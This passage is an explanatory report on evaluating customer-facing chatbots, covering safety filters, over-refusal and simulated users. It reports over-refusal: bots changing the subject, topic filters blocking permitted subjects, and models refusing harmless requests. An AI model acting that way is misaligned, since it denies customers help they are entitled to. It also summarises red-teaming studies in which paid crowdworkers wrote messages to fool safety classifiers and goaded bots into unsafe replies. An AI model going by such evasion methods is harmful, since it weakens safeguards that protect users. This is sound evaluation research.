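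For a bank or a shop, loss of refusals is probably a more realistic danger than emergent misalignment, because its training data would be mostly harmless. The exception would be a company whose old transcripts contain a lot of bad advice, such as a broker whose staff used to recommend reckless investments. Those transcripts would look rather like the data researchers use to cause emergent misalignment deliberately. A company that only writes a system prompt and connects the model to its documents leaves the model's safety training unchanged.

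## Safety filters trained on paid attackers and used on the public

An operator who doesn't trust a model's training can add a separate safety classifier. BlenderBot 3 is the best-documented case because its developers tested the classifier on messages from both crowdworkers and the public.

### What happens when the filter fires

BlenderBot 3 checked messages in both directions. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe the steps:

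1. A classifier reads the user's message along with the conversation so far and labels it safe or unsafe. A keyword list provides another check. The bot also looks for a few subjects, such as self-harm and covid, for which it has prepared answers.
2. If the classifier or the list flags the message, the bot changes the subject.
3. Otherwise the model drafts a reply, and the same checks run on the draft.
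4. If the draft passes, the user sees it. If it doesn't, the bot changes the subject.

The change of subject followed a method that Xu, Ju and colleagues had tested in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). Their bot offered to talk instead about one of 1,087 harmless topics, picked at random, such as Cheetos or the singer Gary Numan.

Changing the subject after an insult is tolerable in a bot built for idle chat. But the customer with the smashed lamp, who called the shop's bot useless, might get an invitation to discuss Cheetos instead of a refund. The classifier would have correctly detected an insult, but this kind of filter can only pass or block a whole message, so it can't drop the insult and let the bot answer the question.

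### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a filter reads 1,000 messages, of which people consider 100 unsafe (the numbers are invented).

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe messages | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

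$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73.$$

Researchers usually multiply this by 100 and would report 73. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures. When Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on conversations about politics, religion, drugs and similar subjects, it had a precision of 100% and a recall of 9.61%. The ordinary average of those is about 55, but the F1 is only 17.53. (Every message in that set counted as sensitive, so no flag could be a false alarm.)

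The 860 safe messages that the filter passed don't appear in any of these formulas. A filter with 40 false alarms among 900 safe messages gets the same F1 as one with 40 among 90,000, although the second wrongly flags customers' messages far less often.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier they had trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It did well on a standard test, scoring an F1 of 83.4 on other comments from the same source.

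They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. A worker could earn up to five points in a session, with two attempts at each. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and had the workers attack the new version. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

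The average worker scored 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. So the original classifier was very easy to fool despite its good F1, and retraining made it much harder to fool.

Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the messages written to fool the classifier. The researchers mixed each set with nine times as many harmless messages from the ConvAI2 conversations and trained a classifier on each. These are the F1 scores after 3,000 offensive messages:

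| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Retrained on ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Retrained on messages written to fool it | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero because the researchers kept only messages it had missed, so that score is not informative by itself. Comparing the two retrained classifiers is more informative because they had equal amounts of new data. The comparison still somewhat favours the one trained on the attacks, because the other probably missed some of the same kinds of messages as the original.

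Retraining on attacks made the classifier catch more offensive comments but also raise more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 100 offensive comments, the original classifier caught about 82 and raised 14 false alarms, while the retrained one caught 86 and raised about 35. An operator would accept four extra catches for 21 more false alarms only if missing an offensive comment were much worse than flagging a harmless one. A test that used only attacks would not have shown the increase in false alarms.

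In the last round, the workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it offensively. Their average score rose again to 2.89, even though they were attacking the best classifier so far. The conversation let them write replies that were offensive only in context. After training on 3,000 replies from this round, a classifier that could read the earlier messages scored 66.4, and one that saw only the last message scored 59.0.

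### From messages to whole conversations

A classifier trained this way has learned from messages people wrote to a classifier, but the public writes to a chatbot, and much of the harm comes from the chatbot's replies. In 2020 Xu and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to hold 14-turn conversations with several bots and goad them into unsafe replies. Three other workers checked the labels. The dataset contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

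Adding these conversations to the training data raised the classifier's F1 on similar conversations from 60.7 to 80.8. Its scores on the older test sets fell by only one or two points.

The researchers then used several classifiers as filters around the same version of BlenderBot and had people judge its replies in 180 hostile conversations. They also counted how often each filter changed the subject in normal chats with crowdworkers.

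| Filter | Acceptable replies in hostile conversations | Changes of subject in normal chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Classifier from the 2019 work | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier, same sources of data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Classifier also trained on the hostile conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The filter in the fourth row reduced unacceptable replies from 81 to 10 and interrupted normal chat less than the weaker filters. So a safer filter isn't necessarily more intrusive. Crowdworkers who compared conversations also showed no clear preference between the bot with this filter and the unfiltered one.

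The topic filter was a worse tradeoff. It blocked politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex or dating, much as Zo had avoided whole subjects. Used alone, it changed the subject in 8.0% of normal replies, and 63% of crowdworkers preferred the bot without it. Adding it to the best safety classifier made about four more of the 180 replies acceptable, but interruptions became 16 times as common.

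All of these people were paid, including the ones chatting normally. The hostile test conversations also came from the same collection as the training data. Workers who got unsafe replies in their first conversation were more likely to take on more, so skilled attackers supplied a disproportionate share of the conversations. The 94.4% is a good estimate of how the filter handles people like these, but a less reliable one for a bored teenager or an angry customer.

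### The filter meets the public

BlenderBot 3 went online in August 2022 with a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments and on the crowdworkers' messages and conversations from 2019 and 2020. After the deployment, Xu and colleagues retrained it with labelled messages from the public. They compared the F1 of both versions on five test sets:

| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
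|---|---|---|
| Conversations with goaded bots (2020) | 80.48 | 80.49 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.96 | 84.36 |
| Messages written to fool a classifier (2019) | 86.21 | 78.71 |
| Ordinary offensive messages (2019) | 93.64 | 93.84 |
| Messages from the deployment | 51.42 | 98.44 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the original classifier did well on everything its developers could have tested before launch, then failed with real users. Xu and colleagues conclude that data from actual use is essential.

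The researchers themselves raise a serious objection to that reading. The original classifier was running during the deployment, so the logs contain only the safety failures it missed. If the model drafted 100 unsafe replies and the filter blocked 90, the logs would contain only the other 10. The filter's true recall would be 90%, but its recall on the logged replies would be zero. The original 2019 classifier scored zero for this reason.

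Users' messages stayed in the logs whether or not the filter had flagged them, which is presumably why the score was 51 rather than near zero. But the gap between 51 and the 80 to 94 on the public datasets doesn't measure the effect of moving from crowdworkers to the public, because some of it comes from how the test set was collected, and we can't tell how much from these figures. A fair test would need a random sample of everything the filter had checked, including the drafts it blocked. Alternatively, the researchers could have scored a second classifier trained on the same data but not used in the deployment.

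The result still supports two narrower claims. First, good scores on four public datasets did not prevent bad replies, since crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate even after filtering. Second, more training examples could correct the filter's mistakes, which is not true of every classifier. In the 2019 experiment, a classifier retrained on messages that had fooled its predecessor scored only 59.9 on other messages from the same round, though it had far fewer examples to learn from. The jump to 98.44 suggests that the public's messages had common features that the crowdworkers' data lacked.

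The 98.44 figure should also be read with caution, because the test data came from the same website and months as the new training data. It shows how well the classifier would handle more data like that, but a chatbot's public users can change quickly. Before the official launch, Meta tried the bot on people who came through a small advertising campaign. They were much less hostile than later users, triggered the classifier less often, and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. After the launch and the news coverage, a large number of conversations were about politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive, so even these early users, who were unpaid members of the public, were a poor sample of the people who came soon after.

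The claim by Xu and colleagues that retraining did not affect safety on the public datasets is true of only three of them. F1 fell by 7.5 points on the messages written to fool a classifier, so the new filter may have become weaker against determined attackers while it adapted to ordinary users.

Xu and colleagues later put the old model back online with the new filter, and users marked 0.15% of its replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.10% during the original deployment. The improvement in F1 did not visibly reduce complaints, but the later test covered only 957 conversations, divided between two models. The 0.15% probably rests on about ten complaints, which is too few to show whether the new filter was better, worse or no different.

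### Training safe replies into the model

A filter offers no protection if someone copies the model without it, so developers have also tried to make the model itself reply safely.

Cleaning the training corpus helps somewhat. In 2020 Xu and colleagues trained the same small model on filtered and unfiltered Reddit comments, a comparison missing from Cercas Curry and Rieser's experiment. They then had each version continue ordinary Reddit conversations. A classifier flagged 15.9% of the unfiltered version's replies. Dropping every exchange that contained an offensive message removed about 30% of the corpus and reduced the flagged share to 5.8%. Dropping all comments by frequent offenders removed about 70% of the corpus but reduced the flagged share only to 11.1%, because many offensive comments came from people who were usually inoffensive.

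The researchers also tried keeping the offensive messages in the corpus and replacing the replies to them with a change of subject, to give the model examples of how to respond to abuse. A model fine-tuned on this data gave acceptable replies 75.6% of the time in the 180 hostile conversations, up from 55.0%. When the same classifier was used as a filter, the rate had been 87.2%.

Another version, trained this way from the start, changed the subject too often. It did so after 97.2% of the Reddit conversations, although the classifier had flagged only about 30% of exchanges in the corpus. It almost never changed the subject in polite chat with crowdworkers, so a developer who tested only with polite people would have missed the problem.

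Xu and colleagues returned to the idea in 2023 with a small version of BlenderBot 3. They first trained it to imitate its good replies from the deployment and avoid its bad ones, then added different kinds of safety examples. A reward model trained on human judgements of good and bad replies scored the quality of the new replies, and the retrained safety classifier labelled them safe or unsafe.

| Training | Quality score | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
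|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies from the deployment | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies to avoid | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus one canned reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus varied canned replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus varied canned replies and counterexamples | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Each of the last four rows adds to the second row, not to the row above it.

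Training the model against examples of unsafe replies barely helped and made many of its replies incoherent. This training lowers the probability of particular sentences without giving the model anything to say instead.

The single canned reply said the subject seemed sensitive and asked to talk about something else. Training on it raised safety in the most hostile conversations from 59.8% to 99.4%, but quality fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The same reply was the right answer to thousands of different messages during training, so the model learned to give it almost regardless of what the user wrote.

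The varied replies mentioned something from the user's message, along the lines of "Talking about football in this context seems to be a sensitive subject". This tied them to the conversation and brought the quality score back up to 87.7%. The researchers also paired harmless messages with the canned replies as counterexamples, and trained the model not to give those replies to harmless messages. This recovered the rest of the lost quality.

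The safety figures are probably too high. The classifier that scored the replies had also picked out the unsafe examples for training, and it was unlikely to flag a canned apology. In 2020 the group had warned that a filtered bot looks perfect when the same filter is used to evaluate it, so it used human judges. The differences in quality are more believable because they are large and were measured with a different model.

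### Over-refusal in current systems

The model with one canned reply is an extreme case of over-refusal. This problem doesn't show up in its safety results, because a bot that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. In a shop, such a bot would refuse even a customer's question about a broken lamp.

Recent research measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Ordinary tests often miss it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two existing jailbreak defences, and with either one the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the model refused about 21% with one defence and about 28% with the other, compared with 12.2% with neither. The paper's own method kept the figure to 15.6%, so some over-refusal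 is avoidable. The experiments used diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right, so the percentages may differ for the models behind most chatbots.

An average can also hide the false alarms that matter to a shop. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a filter called HERALD on seven sets of harmless prompts, using four language models. HERALD wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of prompts on average. It made no mistakes on code and school mathematics, which few customers send to a shop, but it wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of prompts in Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

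Even with false-alarm rates this low, most flags can be wrong when abuse is rare. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them are unsafe, and the filter catches all 100. If it also flags 6.1% of the other 9,900, it blocks 604 harmless messages, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 100 / 704, or 14%. Even at 2.9%, it would block nearly three harmless messages for every unsafe one. Precision falls further as abuse becomes rarer, so a filter tested on data in which a tenth of the messages are offensive will look much more precise than it would be in this shop.

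Developers still use counterexamples to reduce over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to collect them for a general language model. The researchers took harmless requests written like jailbreaks, for instance with a role-play or a hypothetical setting, and had the model answer each one four times. If at least one answer was not a refusal, they used a non-refusing answer as the example to imitate.

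The larger of their two models refused 17.5% of the time. If refusals were random, all four answers to a request would be refusals in only about 0.1% of cases (0.175⁴), but the researchers had to drop 9% of the requests because all four answers were refusals. The model evidently refuses certain harmless requests repeatedly, so asking again is unlikely to help a customer with such a request. These requests also provide no examples for the method to learn from.

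All three papers used test prompts, not customers' messages. Their results can show whether one defence refuses more of the same prompts than another, but not what share of real customers a chatbot turns away. An operator could estimate that share by having people read a random sample of the messages its filter blocked.

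## Simulated customers compared with real people

Whether a customer with a smashed lamp gets a refund depends on the whole conversation, so a single prompt can't test it. Paying people to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so developers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. Shi and colleagues tested chatbots for their invented bank this way, and *T1-Bench* (2026), a more recent set of customer-service tests, also uses a simulator. Such tests help a shop only if the simulator behaves enough like the shop's customers.

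### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that researchers have since repeated with real people. It tests agents, meaning chatbots that can take actions such as cancelling an order, at an invented shop and an invented airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a set of written rules, and 15 tools the agent can use to read or change the data. The test has 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

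One of the shop tasks goes like this:

1. The simulator receives instructions that the agent can't see. It is to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief.
2. The agent has the shop's rules and tools. It has to find out who she is and what she wants, then look up the order.
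3. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do both. It has to tell her that the two options would save her $54.04 and $41.64.
4. Mei chooses to return the bottle, the agent records the return, and the simulator ends the conversation.
5. A program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts.

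The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. An agent that returns the right bottle but never mentions $41.64 therefore fails. An agent that returns it without waiting for Mei's confirmation breaks the shop's rules but can still pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

They also measured how consistently an agent succeeds. If a task passes in $c$ of $n$ runs, the chance that $k$ runs picked from these all pass is

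$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model passes a task in 6 of 10 runs, for instance, the chance that two of those runs picked at random both passed is 15/45, or 33%. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, passed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single run, but its chance of passing the same task in all of eight runs was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so the model evidently passed some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

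The program can check the result only because each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the simulated customer's instructions until they allowed only one outcome. Real customers change their minds, leave halfway through, or don't know what they want. A successor, τ²-bench, is more realistic in one respect. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it adds a telecoms company where the customer can also use tools, as people do when a technician asks them to change a setting.

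### The same tasks with people in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, but its success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could make an agent look nearly nine percentage points better by choosing a different simulator. The tasks may also have been in the newer model's training data.

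They then replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant got four of 18 shop tasks and was told to behave naturally and not make up information. Most groups had about 40 participants.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
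| United States, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

These success rates look low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They had run every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to three that always succeeded. The agent's success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was therefore bound to be 50%. Its rate with the American participants was only about five points lower.

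The calibration error measures how far apart the results are at each level of difficulty:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|.$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the completed tasks. Differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make hard tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

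Regression to the mean probably explains part of this. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put it among the tasks that "always" fail. It would then do better in new runs even with the same simulator. As a rough estimate, if all true success rates from 0 to 100% were equally common, a task with $s$ successes in five runs would have an expected success rate of $(s+1)/7$ in new ones.

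| Successes in the five simulated runs | Expected in new runs with the same simulator | Result with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 57% | 39.0% |

On this assumption, regression to the mean accounts for almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks but only 3 of the 21 points on the moderately difficult ones. Even if people behaved exactly like the simulator, it would also produce an average calibration error of about 8.6, more than half of the 15.1 for Americans. The remaining gaps may be real, but with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could cause a large part of any of them.

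Another result suggests the same thing. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. They attribute this to the new instructions, but some tasks would probably have changed level even if they had repeated the runs with the original instructions. Repeating those runs and comparing them with the human results would distinguish between the two explanations.

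### Differences between dialects

The agent succeeded 11.2 percentage points more often with speakers of Standard American English than with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Regression to the mean can't explain this gap, since both groups drew from the same tasks. After the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

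The cause of the gap between dialects is less clear. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the design can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Participants also classified their own speech. The two groups' messages were nearly the same length on average (12.6 and 12.4 words) and about equally polite. But the agent chose the right action with wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. Analyzing the wording that preceded these mistakes might show whether the agent misunderstood the dialect.

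A test with one default simulator would miss such a gap. Giving the simulator an identity didn't reliably help. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it typical first names and a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indians but rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. The simulated Indians succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the real ones.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, matched for difficulty. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of the failures blamed on people come from ordinary vagueness, which a shop's chatbot has to handle, but others probably come from the role play. In one task, the customer has four requests, each to be made only if the previous one fails: split a payment between two cards, cancel the most expensive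 item, switch everything to the cheapest version, and cancel the order. A participant can easily overlook a step in these instructions, which a real customer wouldn't be following.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used all 165 tasks and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. Its 451 American participants formed three separate groups, and each group went through every task once. The differences between groups showed how much people vary among themselves, which is the fairest standard for judging a simulator.

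The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. With the four simulators that other researchers had trained to behave like people, its success rate was lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

To measure how closely a simulator resembled people, they averaged six scores from 0 to 100:

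$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\right).$$

The four $D$ scores compare style, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to problems. ECE is again the calibration error, this time as a fraction. Eval compares how the simulator and people answer a satisfaction survey.

| Customer | Likeness to people | Calibration error |
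|---|---|---|
| Other groups of people | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |
| HumanLM-opinion (specially trained) | 46.9 | 0.192 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest likeness of the 31 models. Newer or stronger models were not generally more lifelike, as the two Gemini models in the table show, although OpenAI's models tended to become more lifelike.

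As a simulated customer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest likeness scores, but it predicted the agent's success at each level of difficulty as well as another group of people would have. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed might therefore do better with an unlifelike simulator than a lifelike one. Zhou and colleagues graded each task's difficulty by its average result across all the simulators, while Seshadri and colleagues used five runs with one simulator, so Zhou and colleagues' calibration errors are less vulnerable to regression to the mean.

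When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed only a name and postcode when asked for them, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and asked for the refund through PayPal. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

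Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. A simulator that volunteers the order details spares the agent from asking for them. When an agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the real person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and agreed to add bags to that booking. The agent could take this as permission to continue with the mistake.

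Simulators were also too generous in the survey. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale. The automatic check can't replace people's opinions either, since participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. Some of these disagreements probably come from errors in the benchmark, which other researchers have documented. Customers can also be satisfied with something the company doesn't want, such as a refund that its rules forbid, so the company needs to know both whether the agent followed the rules and whether the customer was satisfied.

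### How realistic the paid customers were

The people in these studies were crowdworkers acting out someone else's problem, and they lost no money if the refund failed. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues found words of emotion or frustration in 1.3% of people's messages, the same rate as when GPT-5-mini played the customer. A word list misses quiet annoyance, such as repeating "Wrong reservation", but people who had really lost their luggage would surely have been angrier than the crowdworkers.

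The quality control may have removed some of the more difficult participants. A language model judged whether each person had played the role properly and filled in the survey thoughtfully, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. ConvAI2's organisers discounted their volunteers' ratings for a similar reason. In a check against one author's judgement of 51 conversations, the model wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If the rejected participants were unusually terse or careless, the real difference between simulators and the public is larger than these results suggest.

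A simulator that matched these participants perfectly would still be a poor stand-in for the public on a bad day.

### Comparisons with unpaid users

Two studies from May 2026 avoided role play by using logs of people making their own requests to a chatbot. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M on subjects such as health, travel and job applications. They summarised what each user wanted, then had seven simulators pursue the same goals with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

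Real users typed an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user and prompted only to act like a person, averaged 418 words, and GPT-5.2 averaged 2,102 when it was also given a detailed character to play. The prompted simulators praised the assistant far more often than people did and told it more about their supposed lives. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a test with visual tasks, simulated users wrote messages about as long as people's but sent them much more often, while people mostly worked in silence.

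UserLM, a small model trained on WildChat users' messages, was the simulator closest to real users in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. It wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation, but its mixture of praise, complaints and requests to try again was much more realistic than the other simulators'. UserLM had an advantage because some of the test conversations also came from WildChat.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers measured the gap between real and simulated users with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both groups are spread over the clusters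 in the same proportions. A cluster of curt, commanding users would add to the gap if it contained 3% of real users but almost no simulated ones.

Some simulators did much better here than in Zhou and colleagues' study.

| Users | Likeness in Zhou and colleagues | Gap in coding | Gap in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 92.7 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
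| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |

HumanLM-opinion was the least lifelike of all 31 simulators in customer service but almost equalled the best in coding. One likely reason is that a simulated shop customer has to keep track of order numbers, fallback options and a fixed identity, which is difficult for small models, while a simulated WildChat user only needs a general goal. The studies also used different measures. Zhou and colleagues mostly counted words and phrases, while Mehri and colleagues grouped descriptions of behaviour. Good results in a coding study are therefore not enough reason for a shop to choose a simulator.

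Even the best simulators differed from real users many times more than two groups of real users differed from each other. Mehri and colleagues narrowed the gap in coding slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226, by choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation. Mixing simulators that behaved alike didn't help.

Neither study provides much evidence about abusive users. Liu and colleagues used only the part of WildChat that classifiers had not marked as toxic, and kept only conversations with at least four messages on one task. These filters left out people who insult a bot and leave, and people who never had a task.

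### Whether a more lifelike simulator gives a more accurate test

When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like a person on 50 tasks, its overall likeness to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite phrases fell from 44% of its messages to 28%, still well above people's 11%. But its use of dashes, already far too common, rose from 59% to 73%, and it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

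In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to simulate users in conversational search, where a user looks for information over several turns. They trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier is guessing. None of the prompts they tried brought the AUC below 0.85, but fine-tuning a small model on real users' messages lowered it to 0.45.

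The more lifelike simulator also gave a more accurate test. On turns where the real users' queries found few relevant passages, a prompted simulator overestimated the quality of the search results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to write short messages reduced the error to 0.087, so long messages were only part of the problem. The fine-tuned simulator's error was 0.014, which could be due to chance.

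The likely reason is that prompted simulators write better queries than people. On turns where real users found nothing relevant, the prompted simulator found a relevant passage 57% of the time. Similarly, a shop's simulator that always used the right product names could hide gaps in the company's documents. But the fine-tuning comparison used only 82 held-out turns, and a search system's results are easier to score than a conversation about a refund. Good calibration and a high likeness score also don't always go together, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well calibrated but had a low likeness score.

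### Impatient, evasive and rule-bending customers

Simulated users are cooperative by default, but developers can make them difficult. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives each simulated user a score from 0 to 1 for five personality traits. One with agreeableness at 0.1 and neuroticism at 0.9 is confrontational and easily upset. A developer can then give the same task, such as sending $50 to a friend, to both a patient user and an impatient, sceptical one, and see where the agent fails.

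*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He et al., 2025) changed the simulator's internal activity instead of its instructions, because models told to be impatient tend to drift back to politeness. Its altered version of τ-bench had customers who were impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent. Average success fell by between 2% and 30%, depending on the agent. An agent that used to complete 60 of 100 tasks would complete about 59 after the smallest fall and 42 after the largest. The models date from 2025 and have since had successors, so the range doesn't describe today's agents.

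Different kinds of difficult customer test different abilities. An impatient one refuses to answer a fourth question, so an agent that collects details one at a time fails. An evasive one leaves out the order number, so the agent has to look it up or ask again. A rule-bending one wants something the company forbids, a kind of request τ-bench has always included. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the rules don't allow, and the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. But an accommodating simulator may accept the first refusal. A participant in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote, "This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees". A test that ends after one refusal can't detect an agent that refuses correctly at first but gives in the third time the customer asks.

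Simulated users may also lose patience for different reasons than real people do. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learned to ask useful questions by practising on simulated users whose patience ran out. The training carried over to real people, but they answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulated impatience didn't predict. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. If so, a customer's patience depends on the agent's questions as well as on temperament, and a simulator with a fixed level of impatience will misjudge agents that ask good questions.

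The best way to check a simulated difficult customer is to compare it with difficult people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) paired simulated users of high and low agreeableness with a study in which people went through the same scenarios and took a personality test. This design can show whether disagreeable people behave like disagreeable simulated users. More simply, a shop could take real complaints from its logs and have the simulator continue from the customer's opening message.

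### Requests that arrive in pieces

Even a cooperative customer may give an agent incomplete information. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code, mathematics and database queries, and split them into pieces. In one condition, the model received the whole instruction at once. In another, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. A made-up equivalent for the furniture shop is a customer who asks for a lamp, then says it has to cost less than £40, and only then mentions that it is for a bathroom.

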